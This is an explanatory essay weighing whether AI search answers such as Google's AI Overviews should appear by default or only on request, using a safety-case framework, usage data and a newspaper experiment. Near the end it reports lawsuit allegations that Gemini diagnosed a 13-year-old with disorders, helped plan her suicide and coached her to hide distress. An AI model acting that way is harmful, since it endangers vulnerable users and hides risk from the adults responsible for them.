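# Generative answers shown by default or only on request: the safety case for each

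## How AI answers reach people who did not ask for them

A generative answer is text that an AI model writes in response to a query and that a product shows above or in place of links and source material. Search engines started putting these answers on their results pages in 2023, with different rules for who sees them. Under a default-on rule, the answer appears unless the user, or someone acting for the user, prevents it. Under an opt-in rule, it appears only after someone has asked for it, either once in a setting or each time with a click. The most widely seen default-on answer is Google's AI Overview, a summary that Google adds to its ordinary results page for searches its systems select. AI Overviews had 2.5 billion users by May 2026, according to iPhone in Canada's *Google Search Gets Its Biggest AI Upgrade in 25 Years* (2026). People defend both rules on grounds of safety.

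A patient whose blood test shows a ferritin of 14 might search "is ferritin of 14 low". Ferritin is a protein that stores iron, and a low reading usually means low iron stores. On Google, if the query triggers an AI Overview, the page opens with generated text that the patient did not request. The text interprets the number and links to a few web pages, and the ordinary results start further down. On DuckDuckGo, a user can set the equivalent feature to "on-demand". According to Digital Trends, the same query then brings up links and an Assist button, and the generated answer appears only after a click. If a product keeps the feature off until the user turns it on in the settings, a patient who has never opened them sees only links and may not know that a generated answer was available. The web pages and the model could be the same in all of these cases.

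### How Google makes an AI Overview

The first step is the trigger, the rule or model that decides whether a query gets a generative answer. According to Google's help page for users, *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, an overview appears when Google's systems determine that generative AI "can be especially helpful". Google's guide for site owners, *AI features and your website*, which was online in May 2026, gave a narrower condition. Google shows an overview only where it is "additive to classic Search", so overviews "often don't trigger". Rijo (2026), in *Explaining AI Overviews*, cites Google's advertising documentation, which describes the target as queries with no single right answer. The ferritin question is hard to classify by that description. A laboratory prints a reference range next to the result, which looks like a single right answer, but what the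 number means depends on the patient's age, sex and other conditions. These descriptions are too general for anyone outside Google to work out in advance whether a given query will trigger an overview.

Once the trigger fires, the model generates a set of related searches and runs them at the same time. Google calls this query fan-out in its newer guide for site owners. Google's example is a question about a lawn full of weeds, which leads to searches such as "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". A ferritin query might lead to searches about normal ranges, symptoms and iron tablets. Google's ordinary ranking systems then pull relevant pages from its index, and a model from Google's Gemini family writes a summary from what those pages contain. Generating text from retrieved documents in this way is called retrieval-augmented generation, and it should make the text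 more accurate and more current than the model's training alone would.

According to Google's May guide, its models search for more supporting pages while generating a response, which is why an overview can link to a wider range of pages than the classic results do. A link beside a sentence may therefore lead to a page the system retrieved to support the sentence rather than the page the sentence came from, and readers have to open the link to check.

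Each step can fail separately. The trigger can fire on a question that needed a doctor, the retrieval can bring back a poor page, and the model can misread a good one. Google warns on its help page that AI Overviews "can and will make mistakes" and tells users to check important information in more than one place. Google also keeps changing the system. Southern (2026) reported in *Google Makes Gemini 4 Hydrogen The Default Model In AI Mode* that Google began sending the hardest AI Overview questions to a new model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, in November 2026. Any accuracy figure from before that month describes an earlier version of the product.

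AI Mode is Google's conversational search interface. It answers with generated prose instead of a ranked list of results, and it accepts follow-up questions in the same session. According to *Explaining AI Mode* (Rijo, 2026), it has its own tab, next to Images and Shopping. AI Mode also uses query fan-out, but Google notes that it and AI Overviews may use different models and techniques, so the patient could get somewhat different readings of the ferritin result from the two.

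The important difference for safety is that a user normally enters AI Mode by clicking, but this distinction has become less clear. Since May 2026, users worldwide have been able to type a follow-up question into an AI Overview and continue in AI Mode with the context carried over, as Google announced in *A new era for AI Search*. Google Search also switches to AI Mode automatically when someone attaches a photo or file, according to *Google Search* (2026), a risk assessment by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families. A patient who attaches a photo of a laboratory printout instead of typing the number therefore enters AI Mode without asking for it.

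Google is still changing how searchers reach AI Mode. In late August 2026, some overviews began to load fully expanded, with the follow-up box already open and the ordinary results pushed well down the page. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews Pushing Searchers Into AI Mode, Drops Show More Button* includes a reproduction of the change. In November, *Google Testing Dropping AI Mode Again* (Schwartz, 2026) reported tests that removed both the AI Mode tab and the follow-up box. By the end of that month, the AI Mode button on the home page had become a toggle between the two interfaces (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Search AI Mode Toggle Seems Pivot Like*). *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (Haynes, 2026) argues that AI Mode, AI Overviews and traditional Search are becoming one product. If so, the click that now separates AI Overviews from AI Mode may disappear.

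### From no off switch to a button for each query

"Default-on" and "opt-in" each cover more than one design. It helps to order the designs by how much a person has to do before seeing a generated answer, starting with those that require no action.

Google's AI Overviews appear by default and have no off switch. DuckDuckGo's Search Assist also shows answers by default, but users can turn them off. DuckDuckGo lists the settings as often, sometimes, on-demand and never, with "sometimes" as the default. Gabriel Weinberg, the company's chief executive, describes the policy as AI that is "useful, private, and optional" (Weinberg, in *9 ways DuckDuckGo's Search Assist Differs from Google's AI Overviews*). Brave Search also shows its answers automatically and lets people turn them off, as gHacks' *Brave Search* reported when the feature launched. However, a contributor to a Brave user forum pointed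 out in the thread *Is there a way to turn off Brave AI at my desktop?* that the site stores this choice in a cookie, so anyone whose browser clears cookies on exit will see the answers again at the next visit.

A forced choice falls between showing AI answers by default and showing them only on request. There is no default setting, and each person must pick one before going on, much as owners of new phones in the European Union must pick a browser. Neither option then gains from people leaving a setting unchanged, but the choice interrupts them, and they may not yet have any basis for making it.

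Some search engines show no generative answer until the user acts. One version is a setting to turn on. Google uses this for experiments in Search Labs, its testbed for new features, where AI Overviews began before their 2024 launch, and for Personal Intelligence, which lets AI Mode draw on a user's Gmail and Photos only if the user connects them. The choice applies to every later search, so someone who turned the feature on in March will, in a sense, get unrequested answers in October. The strictest version requires the user to press a button for each query. DuckDuckGo's on-demand setting works this way, as does Quick Answer on Kagi, a subscription search engine, where the button is used after the results load. Kagi also produces an answer automatically when a query ends in a question mark. This is convenient for people who know about it, but close to default-on for people who punctuate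 out of habit, although Kagi lets them disable it.

A search engine can show AI answers by default and still show few of them if its trigger, the rule that decides which searches get an answer, is strict. According to Digital Trends, DuckDuckGo's "sometimes" setting shows an answer only when it is highly relevant. A safety argument about a default has to specify both whether answers appear by default or on request and what triggers them, because changing either one changes what people see.

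### What a Google user can switch off

Google's help page classes AI Overviews as a core feature of Search, like knowledge panels (the boxes of facts about a person or place), and adds that "Features cannot be turned off." When users asked why in 2024, Google replied that it had tested the feature extensively in Search Labs and that its goal was to help people find information quickly and reliably. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Overviews FAQs Including Why You Can't Disable AI Overviews* (2024) reprinted the reply and doubted that it answered the question. The doubt is fair, because the reply gives a reason for offering overviews but none for not letting users turn them off. Users still could not turn them off in November 2026, when Tangermann (2026) complained about this in *It's Awful That Google Won't Just Let Users Turn Off AI Overviews*, during a dispute over Google's terms for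 schools.

Google instead offers a "Web" filter, introduced together with AI Overviews in 2024, which shows only text-based links. Users select it after performing a search, when the overview may already be on the screen, and have to select it again for the next search. *You Can't Turn Off Google's AI Search, But You Can Avoid It* (Corbett, 2026) explains how to make the filter permanent in the Chrome browser by adding a custom search engine with a particular web address. Corbett then lost the top news stories, the Wikipedia summaries and the use of the search bar as a calculator. Adding "-ai" to the end of a query also removes the overview, she reports, but only for that query. These workarounds help people who already know that they want to avoid overviews and are willing to look up how, which probably excludes the patient with the ferritin result.

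Several other Google controls are easy to mistake for an off switch:

- Turning off the AI experiments in Search Labs stops the experiments and leaves ordinary AI Overviews in place.
- A setting that Google announced on November 30, 2026 lets people keep their search history while refusing its use for AI training, as McNeal (2026), in *Google Search will let you opt out of AI training*, reported. It governs what Google does with the searches and has no bearing on what appears on the page.
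- Website owners can now withdraw their sites from Google's generative features. Google tested this control in June 2026 after a requirement from the UK's competition regulator. Inclusion is the default, Rijo notes, so here too the burden falls on whoever wants out. A hospital that withdraws its pages keeps them out of the overview, and its patients still see an overview that Google has written from other sites.

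Google changed its technical guide for site owners in July 2026 because of the site-owner control, listing inclusion as a condition for appearing in an AI answer. The larger change for searchers came in May, when Google rebuilt the search box to expand for long questions, accept images and files, and suggest fuller wording. Nobody can opt out of the new box. But Google told TechRadar that users would "continue to get a range of results" (*This new search box does not mean that you'll only get AI*), and it gave the same assurance in its own announcement.

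The redesign did not put an AI answer on every query. The best public figures come from firms that track search results. In July 2026, Similarweb found AI Overviews on about 43% of queries and Semrush on about 48%, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (2026). Common Sense Media's statement that AI answers top "most queries in the U.S." slightly overstates those figures, and Corbett's remark that any question brings one up greatly overstates them. The share is clearly rising, though, with Similarweb's figure up from about 15%. Overviews also appear more often than average on informational queries, the kind a patient types. The guide that replaced the May page omits the sentence saying that overviews "often don't trigger."

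### What a safety case has to state

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a product is acceptably safe for a stated use and group of users. Engineers write them for railways and nuclear plants. A safety case starts with a claim specific enough to test. "AI Overviews are safe" is too vague, but evidence could support or refute the claim that "it is acceptably safe to show AI Overviews by default to adults in the United States who look up routine blood test results." The argument then gives reasons, such as that the system withholds summaries for dangerous questions, that the summaries agree with clinical guidance, and that people with a worrying result call a doctor whatever they read. Each reason needs its own evidence, and evidence about adults would not be enough to support the same claim about twelve-year-olds.

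An opt-in design also needs a safety case. Its defenders must show that people who click understand what they are getting, and that people who never click are no worse off with links alone. Links also lead to bad advice, so a fair assessment compares the generated answer with what the patient would otherwise have read.

Most of the dispute depends on four quantities. Exposure is how many people, and which people, see generative answers. The error rate is the share of those answers that are wrong or leave out something important. Reliance is how often people believe or act on an answer without checking it. Severity is how much damage an error does when someone relies on it, which may be a wasted afternoon or a missed diagnosis. Multiplying the four gives a rough measure of harm. This has to be calculated separately for each kind of question, since a low average error rate can hide a high one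 on the few questions where mistakes are dangerous. The choice of default directly affects exposure. It may also affect reliance, if people treat answers they requested differently from answers shown by default, but that has to be tested.

Common Sense Media applies the American suicide rate to roughly 270 million US users of Google and estimates about 38,000 expected deaths a year among them. It calculates that a system that caught 95% of crisis searches would still miss about 1,900 signals annually. This calculation multiplies exposure by a miss rate, and it shows why a small percentage matters at Google's size. But 1,900 is 5% of 38,000, so the calculation assumes that each of those people made one such search. It also leaves out reliance, meaning how many of them would have acted on a hotline number had one appeared, so the 1,900 are missed chances to help rather than deaths.

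## The case for showing answers by default

Google has explained its reasons for AI Overviews piecemeal, in blog posts, help pages and interviews. The fullest statement is a short guide, *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (March 2025). Google writes that overviews help with complicated questions that used to take several searches, and that people who use them search more and are more satisfied. It also says an overview should appear only where it has "high confidence in the quality of the responses", and lists protections such as red-teaming (tests that try to provoke bad output) and stricter source requirements for questions about health or money.

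This falls well short of a safety case. Google gives no error rate in the guide, does not say which users its evidence covers, and sets no level of harm at which it would withdraw the feature. No company seems to have published a full safety case for a default-on answer feature, though one may exist. The argument below is therefore reconstructed from Google's statements where they exist and otherwise from the premises a defender would need.

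DuckDuckGo and Brave take a milder position, showing answers by default but letting users turn them off. DuckDuckGo presents its AI as optional, and this choice seems to be part of why it finds the default acceptable.

The claim is roughly that adults making everyday searches are at least as well off with overviews as with links alone, and that Google withholds overviews where this is doubtful. The argument for it has five steps, each of which depends heavily on one premise.

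### People who need a plain answer may never find the setting

In an April 2026 podcast interview, Liz Reid, Google's head of Search, argued that people drop many questions before typing them because finding the answer looks like too much work (PPC Land, *Google's Liz Reid on who will own search*). A generated answer lowers the effort, so people ask more of these questions. Reid also said that an overview can give a Hindi speaker information that few Hindi web pages carry.

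Google does not connect this to the default, but someone who struggles with a page of medical links because of language, poor reading or lack of time is also unlikely to search a settings menu for a feature they have never heard of. AI Mode, Google's own opt-in experiment, fits this pattern. Google built it after requests from what it calls "power users" and released it first to paying subscribers, and the patient with the ferritin result was probably in neither group.

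This argument depends most on the premise that these people gain. Google's evidence for that is user satisfaction and use. Its parent company, Alphabet, reported that searches grew by more than 10% for the types of query where overviews apply. But a patient who gets a wrong reading of a blood test and feels relieved may be just as satisfied, and just as likely to come back, as one who gets a correct reading. Readers who cannot manage English medical pages also gain the most from a Hindi summary but are the least able to check it against those pages. So the first step is a good reason to make plain answers easy to reach, but it also raises the standard of accuracy that those answers have to meet.

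### Links contain errors too

Search results have always included bad pages, and a fair comparison has to count them. In *AI Overviews*, a post from May 2024, shortly after the US launch, Google wrote that overviews were "on par" with featured snippets for accuracy in its tests. Featured snippets are the older boxes that show a passage from a web page above the results. Google added that errors in overviews usually come from a misread query, a misread page or a shortage of good pages, and that other search features have the same problems.

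The post's best-known example partly fits this account. Someone asked Google how many rocks to eat, and the overview drew on a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website. A list of links could have led to the same article, but a person who opens the page sees all of it and is more likely to notice the joke than a person who reads an extract in Google's layout.

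This step of the argument requires overviews to be at least as accurate as the pages people would otherwise read, and Google's comparison with featured snippets does not establish that. A featured snippet is also an extract that Google selects and displays by default, so an overview could match its accuracy and still be less accurate than the pages a careful reader would have opened. 9to5Google also noted at the time that Google shared no data to support the comparison. Independent tests are needed to determine whether overviews are as accurate as those pages.

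A related worry is that people stop reading once they have a summary, so they can't notice its mistakes. A large experiment at a newspaper provides relevant evidence.

### The Washington Post experiment

In October and November 2024, before launching a feature called Ask The Post AI, The Washington Post tested default-on AI answers in its website's search. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses the records of 37,561 readers. Over 38 days, the newspaper assigned readers to a group at their first search. The 26,639 readers in the control group saw an ordinary ranked list of articles. The 10,922 in the treatment group automatically saw an AI answer above the ordinary results, with links to up to five articles. Both groups searched the same archive.

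Readers who saw AI answers searched 29% more often, making 2.26 searches each against 1.75 in the control group. They opened 19% fewer articles per search. The extra searches made up for this, so each reader opened slightly more articles overall, 1.84 against 1.75. What they did immediately after a search changed a good deal:

| Next action after a search | Links only | AI answer above links |
|---|---|---|
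| Opened an article from the ordinary results | 52.9% | 32.1% |
| Opened an article cited in the AI answer | 0% | 14.3% |
| Searched again | 10.4% | 21.6% |
| Browsed elsewhere on the site | 15.5% | 10.8% |
| Ended the session | 21.1% | 21.3% |

Follow-up searches doubled. The answers may have made readers curious or failed to satisfy them, and the records don't show which.

The paper's most striking figure is an 82% rise in the information each reader consumed, but this counts every displayed answer as one opened article, even if nobody read the answer. Measured in words, the rise is 14%, from 1,710 to 1,953 per reader, and roughly half of that came from articles. Time on article and search pages rose by 20%.

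Lee and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether AI answers narrow the news people see, and they found that the answers broaden it. They sorted the archive into 58 topics and treated the 14 that reached the most control readers as a shared core. Readers with AI answers consumed 69% more on those core topics, and the share of readers who met any of them rose from 37% to 55%. Consumption also spread more widely, and the "effective number of topics" (four for someone who divides their reading evenly among four topics) rose from 4.58 to 5.55. The answers themselves account for almost all of the gain in shared material. In opened articles alone, the share of readers who reached a core topic fell slightly, from 36.9% to 35.1%, and the spread within each reader's topics did not measurably change.

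The share of readers in the treatment group varied from day to day, and the newspaper did not disclose its assignment code or intended ratio. The groups also differed slightly before their first search. For example, 64% of control readers and 60% of treatment readers had entered through the home page. Together, the measured differences were statistically significant but explained only about half a percent of the variation in who saw which version. The researchers compared readers who had first searched on the same day, and separately adjusted for twelve characteristics and the week of entry. The adjustment barely changed the main results. The increase in searches per reader, for instance, went from 0.514 to 0.510. Unmeasured differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the 21-point drop in clicks on ordinary results, but could more plausibly explain the 5% rise in articles opened.

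Unrequested answers did not stop these readers from opening articles, which supports showing answers by default. The result does not transfer easily to Google, because everything in the newspaper's archive had passed through one newsroom. The system had no supplement seller's page on ferritin to retrieve, and a reader who searched again stayed among the same newspaper's articles. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the answers were accurate or whether readers understood them. The control group had no AI answers, so the experiment does not compare showing answers by default with showing them on request.

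### The trigger can hold answers back

In 2024 Google restricted when AI Overviews appear for health queries, said it aimed to keep them off hard news, and improved its detection of nonsensical questions. The 2025 guide describes a goal of keeping them off "highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics" and limits on showing them for "data voids", searches for which the web has little good material.

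Health questions as a class are still eligible for an overview. Google groups them with financial questions as "Your Money or Your Life" queries, for which it wants more reliable sources and often adds advice to consult an expert. So the patient would probably get an overview of the ferritin result, perhaps with a reminder to ask a doctor.

This step works only if the trigger can detect a dangerous question from a few words. That is hard, because "is ferritin of 14 low" looks the same whether it comes from a healthy runner or from someone with undiagnosed internal bleeding. According to Reid, as reported by PPC Land, Google learns from user behaviour when an overview adds value, much as it learned when to show the weather box. In the interviewers' example, "What is a Corgi?" brings up an overview and "Corgi" does not. User behaviour is good evidence of whether people wanted an explanation,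 but much weaker evidence of whether it was right, since most users cannot tell. To judge accuracy, Google relies on its own quality reviews, and its guide gives no results from them.

Reid also said that Google shows overviews for more kinds of query as its models improve. That is reasonable, but evidence about the queries that triggered overviews last year does not cover the kinds added since.

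### Built-in safeguards protect people who change nothing

Few people change their settings, so a safeguard that works automatically protects more people than one they have to switch on. Google often appeals to this idea. When Common Sense Media criticised Google's AI search tools for children in July 2026, a company spokesman pointed to the "guardrails built into Search" and to extra layers of protection in the AI tools, as quoted in *Scathing Analysis Concludes Google Search's AI Tools Are Bad for Kids* (Klein, 2026). *5 new ways to level up your learning with Search* (Verma, 2026) described Google's new study tools as "safe by design". A more concrete example, from November, is Google's plan to have Search automatically take pupils with student accounts through some homework problems step by step instead of giving the answer, starting with a pilot in selected US schools (Schwartz, 2026,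 *Google To Turn Off Google Search For K-12 Schools*).

However, Google could put all of these safeguards behind a button, and everyone who pressed it would have the same protection. The safeguards support showing overviews by default only on the assumption that many people would otherwise take their questions to a chatbot or forum with weaker protections. Google comes close to making this argument when it writes that, because overviews work with its ranking systems, they generally do not "hallucinate" as other AI products might. The assumption is plausible for some users, but Google gives no figures for how many would go elsewhere or what they would find.

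When everyone uses the same product, a safeguard failure also affects everyone. Outsiders have trouble judging what the safeguards should achieve. Google says in its guide that overviews follow its content policies for Search, but Common Sense Media found no mention of AI Overviews or AI Mode in those policies or in Google's family-safety guidance.

### Wide use exposes faults sooner

Before the 2024 launch, Google tested overviews in Search Labs, ran red-team exercises and tried the feature on a portion of live traffic. These tests did not prevent the advice about rocks or a suggestion to use glue to make cheese stick to pizza. Almost nobody had asked about eating rocks before, so a sample of typical queries would not have contained the question. Google wrote afterwards that there is "nothing quite like having millions of people using the feature", and reported more than a dozen technical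 improvements.

Scale helps reveal rare faults. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a fault appears once in ten million searches. A test group of 100,000 people who each search ten times a day would meet it about once every ten days, and might not report it. With a billion searches a day, it would appear about 100 times a day, and someone would probably complain. But the people who met it would not have volunteered to test anything.

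The argument depends on people noticing the harmful faults. They noticed the glue because it was absurd, but an overview that gives a slightly wrong threshold for iron deficiency gives nobody a reason to take a screenshot or press the thumbs-down button. Even with mass use, users are therefore likely to find ridiculous errors quickly and believable ones slowly, if at all, and the believable errors are the ones people act on. Google's published violation rate may also leave out such errors. Google found a breach of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that showed an overview, but those policies cover material such as harmful or obscene content, and don't necessarily cover ordinary factual mistakes.

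Google launched AI Mode, like AI Overviews, as an opt-in experiment. The reason it gave in the 2025 guide was that AI Mode "won't always get it right". Starting with volunteers is compatible with the case for showing answers by default if volunteers find the obvious faults first and users find the rest after a wider release. But then Google would have to say what standard a product must meet before it moves from volunteers to everyone, and how AI Overviews had met it by May 2024.

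### The commercial objection

Critics say Google shows answers by default because it profits from them. They repeated this criticism in November 2026, after Google announced that it would turn Search off for American school pupils' accounts until administrators turned it on, and schools learned that they could not keep Search while banning its AI features. Senator Richard Blumenthal accused the company of "once again prioritizing profits over people", according to Tangermann. The plan also made some parents and educators wonder about Google's motives, according to NPR's *Why is Google cutting off search from AI-free schools?* (2026). Google replied that it was offering schools "more choice, not less".

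Google has a commercial interest in overviews. Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI Overviews* reports that Reid has called advertising revenue with overviews "relatively stable" while the number of searches grows. In the April interview, she added that longer, more conversational queries allow better-targeted ads, and that Google looks at whether people come back to Search more often. But she also said that fewer than a quarter of searches carry any ads. Ads inside overviews are still rare. The advertising analytics firm Adthena put their frequency at 0.12% in the United States in April 2026.

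None of this shows that overviews are unsafe. A company can make money from a feature that helps people, and an error does the same damage whoever profits from the page. But Google gains if people accept its satisfaction figures and its comparison with featured snippets, and only Google can see the evidence behind them, so they should count for less than results that outsiders can check.

The objection is stronger against the lack of an off switch than against the default itself, because the safety case doesn't require Google to leave one out. If Google added a switch, people who never open their settings would still see plain answers, the trigger would still withhold some answers, and enough users would almost certainly leave answers on to expose faults.

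## The case for waiting until people ask

An off switch would satisfy many of the people who object to AI Overviews. Tangermann writes that users have pleaded with Google for an AI-free search, and NPR reports that Senator Ed Markey demanded that Google let schools disable the AI without losing Search. An opt-in rule would also cover people who never look for a switch.

Few organisations argue that generative answers should appear only on request for everyone. Common Sense Media wants this for children. Fowler (2026), in *Google's AI Search is failing kids*, recommends that Google turn off AI Overviews and AI Mode by default on minors' and school accounts and let parents and schools turn them on. Fowler works for the organisation's Youth AI Safety Institute, which discloses funding from makers of some of the products it evaluates. Kagi's principles say that AI in search should be "opt-in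 and on-demand". DuckDuckGo and Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, take the milder position that people should be able to refuse.

These companies have a commercial interest too, and Kagi's arguments deserve the same caution as Google's. Kagi's *Changelog* (2026) for November 5 attacked Google's plan for schools and offered Kagi as an alternative to "mandatory AI". In the same update, Kagi opened its search engine to people without an account.

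### What four products do by default

Of the four products below, only Kagi holds back its search answers until the user asks, and even Kagi makes an exception.

| Product | If the user changes nothing | What the user can change | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| DuckDuckGo Search Assist | Answers appear on some searches | Frequency, answers by button only, or never | Default-on with an off switch |
| Brave's Answer with AI | Answers appear on some searches | On or off | Default-on with an off switch |
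| Kagi Quick Answer | A button appears; a question mark brings up an answer | The question-mark trigger, or all AI in search | Opt-in with one automatic trigger |
| Firefox AI features | The browser offers the features | Block any or all of them | Offered by default; page summaries on request |

DuckDuckGo's default resembles Google's, but its answers appear less often and are shorter. In DuckDuckGo's *Building useful, private, optional AI directly into search, with Search Assist* (2026), a product manager said they appear on about a quarter of searches. The first version is usually two sentences long because, Weinberg argues, a shorter answer has fewer chances to include something made up. When the company doubts that an answer is better than the other results, it moves the answer down the page or leaves it out. DuckDuckGo also runs a separate version of its search engine with every AI feature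 turned off.

In mid-2026, Kagi added a switch to turn off all AI features in search and said it planned to offer the choice to new users when they join. Kagi said it had hesitated because adding an off switch while investing in AI elsewhere might confuse people. Its September changelog lists a fix for Quick Answer still appearing after users had disabled AI.

Brave users report similar trouble. One wrote in *AI answer won't go away on Android* that they had to turn the answers off again for every search, after Brave had already generated one. A reply explained that the search engine and the browser have separate settings. In another thread, *Brave Search still answering with AI despite the setting being turned off?*, a reply apparently from Brave's staff mentions open bug reports about the switch. Turning the answers off protects people only if the setting lasts, though forum complaints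 can't show how common the fault is.

Firefox's controls cover the browser's own features, such as translation, a sidebar chatbot and suggested names for tab groups. The feature closest to a generative answer is the link preview, which shows a page's key points when the user clicks and holds a link. According to Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox*, one switch blocks all current and future generative features, and the choice survives updates. Mozilla's *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* adds that the controls do not cover search engines. Someone who has blocked everything in Firefox therefore still sees AI Overviews on Google.

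### How many people say no

Mozilla has published the clearest figures on how many people turn AI features off when given the choice. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Enzor-DeMeo (2026) recalls that as Mozilla's new chief executive he sped up work on Firefox's AI controls after a backlash against his talk of AI in the browser, but "almost nobody used" them. In the months after the February 2026 release, about 1% of users turned AI off completely and 3% turned off particular features. The other 96% or so may have liked the features, never opened the settings, or not noticed any AI in Firefox. Enzor-DeMeo told the press that the choice mattered more than the percentage, according to The Next Web's *Firefox's AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it*.

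Zac Pappis, who leads user research at DuckDuckGo, said in a company podcast (DuckDuckGo, 2026) that about 13% of American adults in its polling had turned off AI features in search or a browser. This is higher than Mozilla's figure, but the two are compatible because Mozilla counted changes in one browser and DuckDuckGo asked about any product.

DuckDuckGo's public vote in January 2026 is much weaker evidence. TechSpot reports that 90% of more than 175,000 voters chose no AI, but anyone on the web could vote, and Weinberg says the vote went viral among opponents of AI. He puts the split among DuckDuckGo's own users nearer 50–50. DuckDuckGo does not seem to have published how many people choose each Search Assist setting, nor do Brave and Kagi seem to have published comparable figures. None of these numbers measures how many people ask for answers when they have to, which is what a defender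 of opt-in would most want to know.

### Why asking might make an answer safer

The claim is that a search page is acceptably safe if everyone gets links and only people who ask get generated text. This holds only if requiring people to ask reduces their exposure to generated text, their reliance on it, or both.

Someone who presses a button for an AI answer should know that AI wrote it. When the answer appears by default, readers rely on a label to tell them this, and Fowler complains that Google's warning is in tiny type. John B. King Jr., a former US education secretary who advises the Institute, says children may treat the answer as if it came from an expert. But buttons can be unclear too, since neither "Assist" nor "Quick Answer" contains the word AI. Readers who know that AI wrote the text still have to work out whether it is right. Kagi compares a good AI tool to an autopilot that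 hands control back when it fails, and says that language models cannot judge their own confidence well enough to do this.

Having to ask is also supposed to make people think first. On DuckDuckGo's on-demand setting, the patient with the ferritin result sees the links first and may notice a hospital's page before pressing the button. This is the weakest premise in the case, because a click takes less than a second and people who click every day probably stop thinking about it. Kagi's Android app now has a Quick Answer button next to the search suggestions, so users can ask before they see any results. Experiments in which people must ask before seeing an AI's advice can test the premise. If it is false, opt-in still reduces the number of people who see a wrong answer, but it doesn't protect those who ask.

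Showing answers only on request should limit the damage from a fault that nobody knows about, but how much depends on how the fault is discovered. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a fault affects one answer in a million, and that a search engine shows a billion answers a day by default or 50 million on request. The fault then reaches 1,000 people a day by default and 50 on request. If the company notices after 500 people have seen the fault, the smaller audience delays discovery from half a day to ten days without reducing the number of people affected by then. It does reduce the number affected during the repair. If that takes two days, the fault reaches another 2,000 people by default and another 100 on request. If nobody ever notices, because the error is a slightly wrong threshold for iron deficiency, the fault reaches 365,000 people in a year by default and 18,250 on request. Showing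 answers only on request therefore helps most with believable errors and least with absurd ones, which people report quickly.

DuckDuckGo limits exposure in a similar way when it adds a language. Its first Italian answers appeared further down the page, where fewer people would presumably see them, until the company was confident enough to move them up.

Opt-in also means that the people least able to judge an AI answer, such as children, get one only if someone has decided they should. In a survey by Common Sense Media, 75% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used or interacted with AI summaries in search. Parents and schools can disable Google's Gemini chatbot, but not the AI in Search. In the group's tests, AI Overviews often missed signs of a child in crisis, although Google told Education Week (2026) that it could not replicate many of the results.

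A button alone would not stop a curious eleven-year-old, though. For children, this step works only if an adult controls the setting, as Common Sense Media proposes. Adults who are ill or frightened have nobody to control it for them, and fear gives them a reason to press the button.

### Consent as a reason of its own

DuckDuckGo argues mainly from consent. In *Yes AI or No AI, that is the question*, Weinberg launched the public vote and asked, "Did anyone give you a choice?" Pappis compares AI features with the cookies and social logins of the 2010s, which also spread without much demand from users. He criticises companies that "turned AI on by default without really asking for consumer consent". DuckDuckGo also turned Search Assist on by default, so it falls short of that standard, though it makes refusing easy.

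A doctor normally needs a patient's consent even for a treatment that would certainly help. By the same reasoning, the patient with the ferritin result is entitled to decide whether an AI interprets it, even if the AI would get it right. But nobody consents to search rankings or knowledge panels either, and Google puts overviews in the same category, so a defender of consent has to explain why generated text is different. The best answer is probably that an overview gives the reader new text that no person has checked, while a ranking puts other people's pages in order.

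People also need to know what they are agreeing to. Enzor-DeMeo concluded from Firefox's experience that there is no agreed definition of AI. He says most people valued Firefox's translation feature, which he describes as machine learning. Mozilla calls the same feature generative AI on its help page, so a person who refuses "AI" may not mean to refuse translation.

An off switch would meet much of the demand for consent. According to Pappis, people who avoided AI features or turned them off mostly wanted opt-out rights, disclosure and a way to trace their data. Those requests are a reason to prefer DuckDuckGo's design to Google's, but only a weak reason to hide answers until people ask. Consent also can't establish that a product is safe, because people can freely choose something that harms them.

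### People who opened a chatbot themselves

Several lawsuits concern people who used an AI product deliberately. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, are suing OpenAI over advice they allege ChatGPT gave him. In January 2026, Google and the AI companion service Character.AI agreed to settle several suits by families of teenagers. *Google sued over suicide-related AI chats on school computer* (The New Indian Express, 2026) mentions both the Raine suit and the settlements in covering a newer, more complicated case.

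In November 2026, the parents of a 13-year-old girl in North Carolina sued Google. They allege that over several months its Gemini chatbot told her she had severe psychological disorders, helped her plan her suicide and funeral, and coached her to hide her distress. Her parents intervened in March 2026. Google said it was reviewing the claims and took them very seriously, and that AI Mode has safeguards against self-harm. The case has since moved to federal court, according to Law360's *Google Sued Over Claims Its School AI Fueled Suicide Plot*.

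According to EdTech Law Center's *Emma v. Google* (2026), a page by the family's lawyers, Google's AI first appeared when Emma ran an ordinary search on her school laptop, without looking for a chatbot. Her school had blocked the Gemini app and ChatGPT but not Google Search. If this is right, the AI in Search bypassed the school's earlier decision, and an opt-in rule controlled by the school might have prevented the first contact.

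It is much less clear that a button for Emma herself would have helped later. By March she was allegedly exchanging thousands of messages a month with Gemini, and at one point she asked how to stop. A child in that state would very likely have pressed the button.

These lawsuits can't show whether people who choose to use AI are harmed more often than people who don't, because they give no rates. Long conversations also carry different risks from an AI-generated paragraph above search results. But if the allegations are true, someone can open a chatbot on purpose, know that it is AI and still be seriously harmed. An answer shown only on request therefore needs the same safeguards for people in crisis as one shown by default.

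### Who would ask, and who would never find the button

People who opt in may trust AI more than other users do. Suppose that one user in five asks for answers, and that these users are twice as likely as the average user to act on an answer without checking it. If everything else is equal, they account for 40% of the harm when answers are shown by default. Switching to opt-in would then remove 60% of the harm, even though it would cut the number of readers by 80%. The reduction in harm would be smaller still if people ask mostly about things that frighten them, because errors on those questions do the most damage.

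Still, these users would have seen the answers under either rule, so their greater trust can't by itself make opt-in more harmful. Opt-in would be more harmful only if it changed their behaviour for the worse, for example by making them trust an answer more because they had asked for it. That is possible, and it is the reverse of what the "moment of thought" premise assumes.

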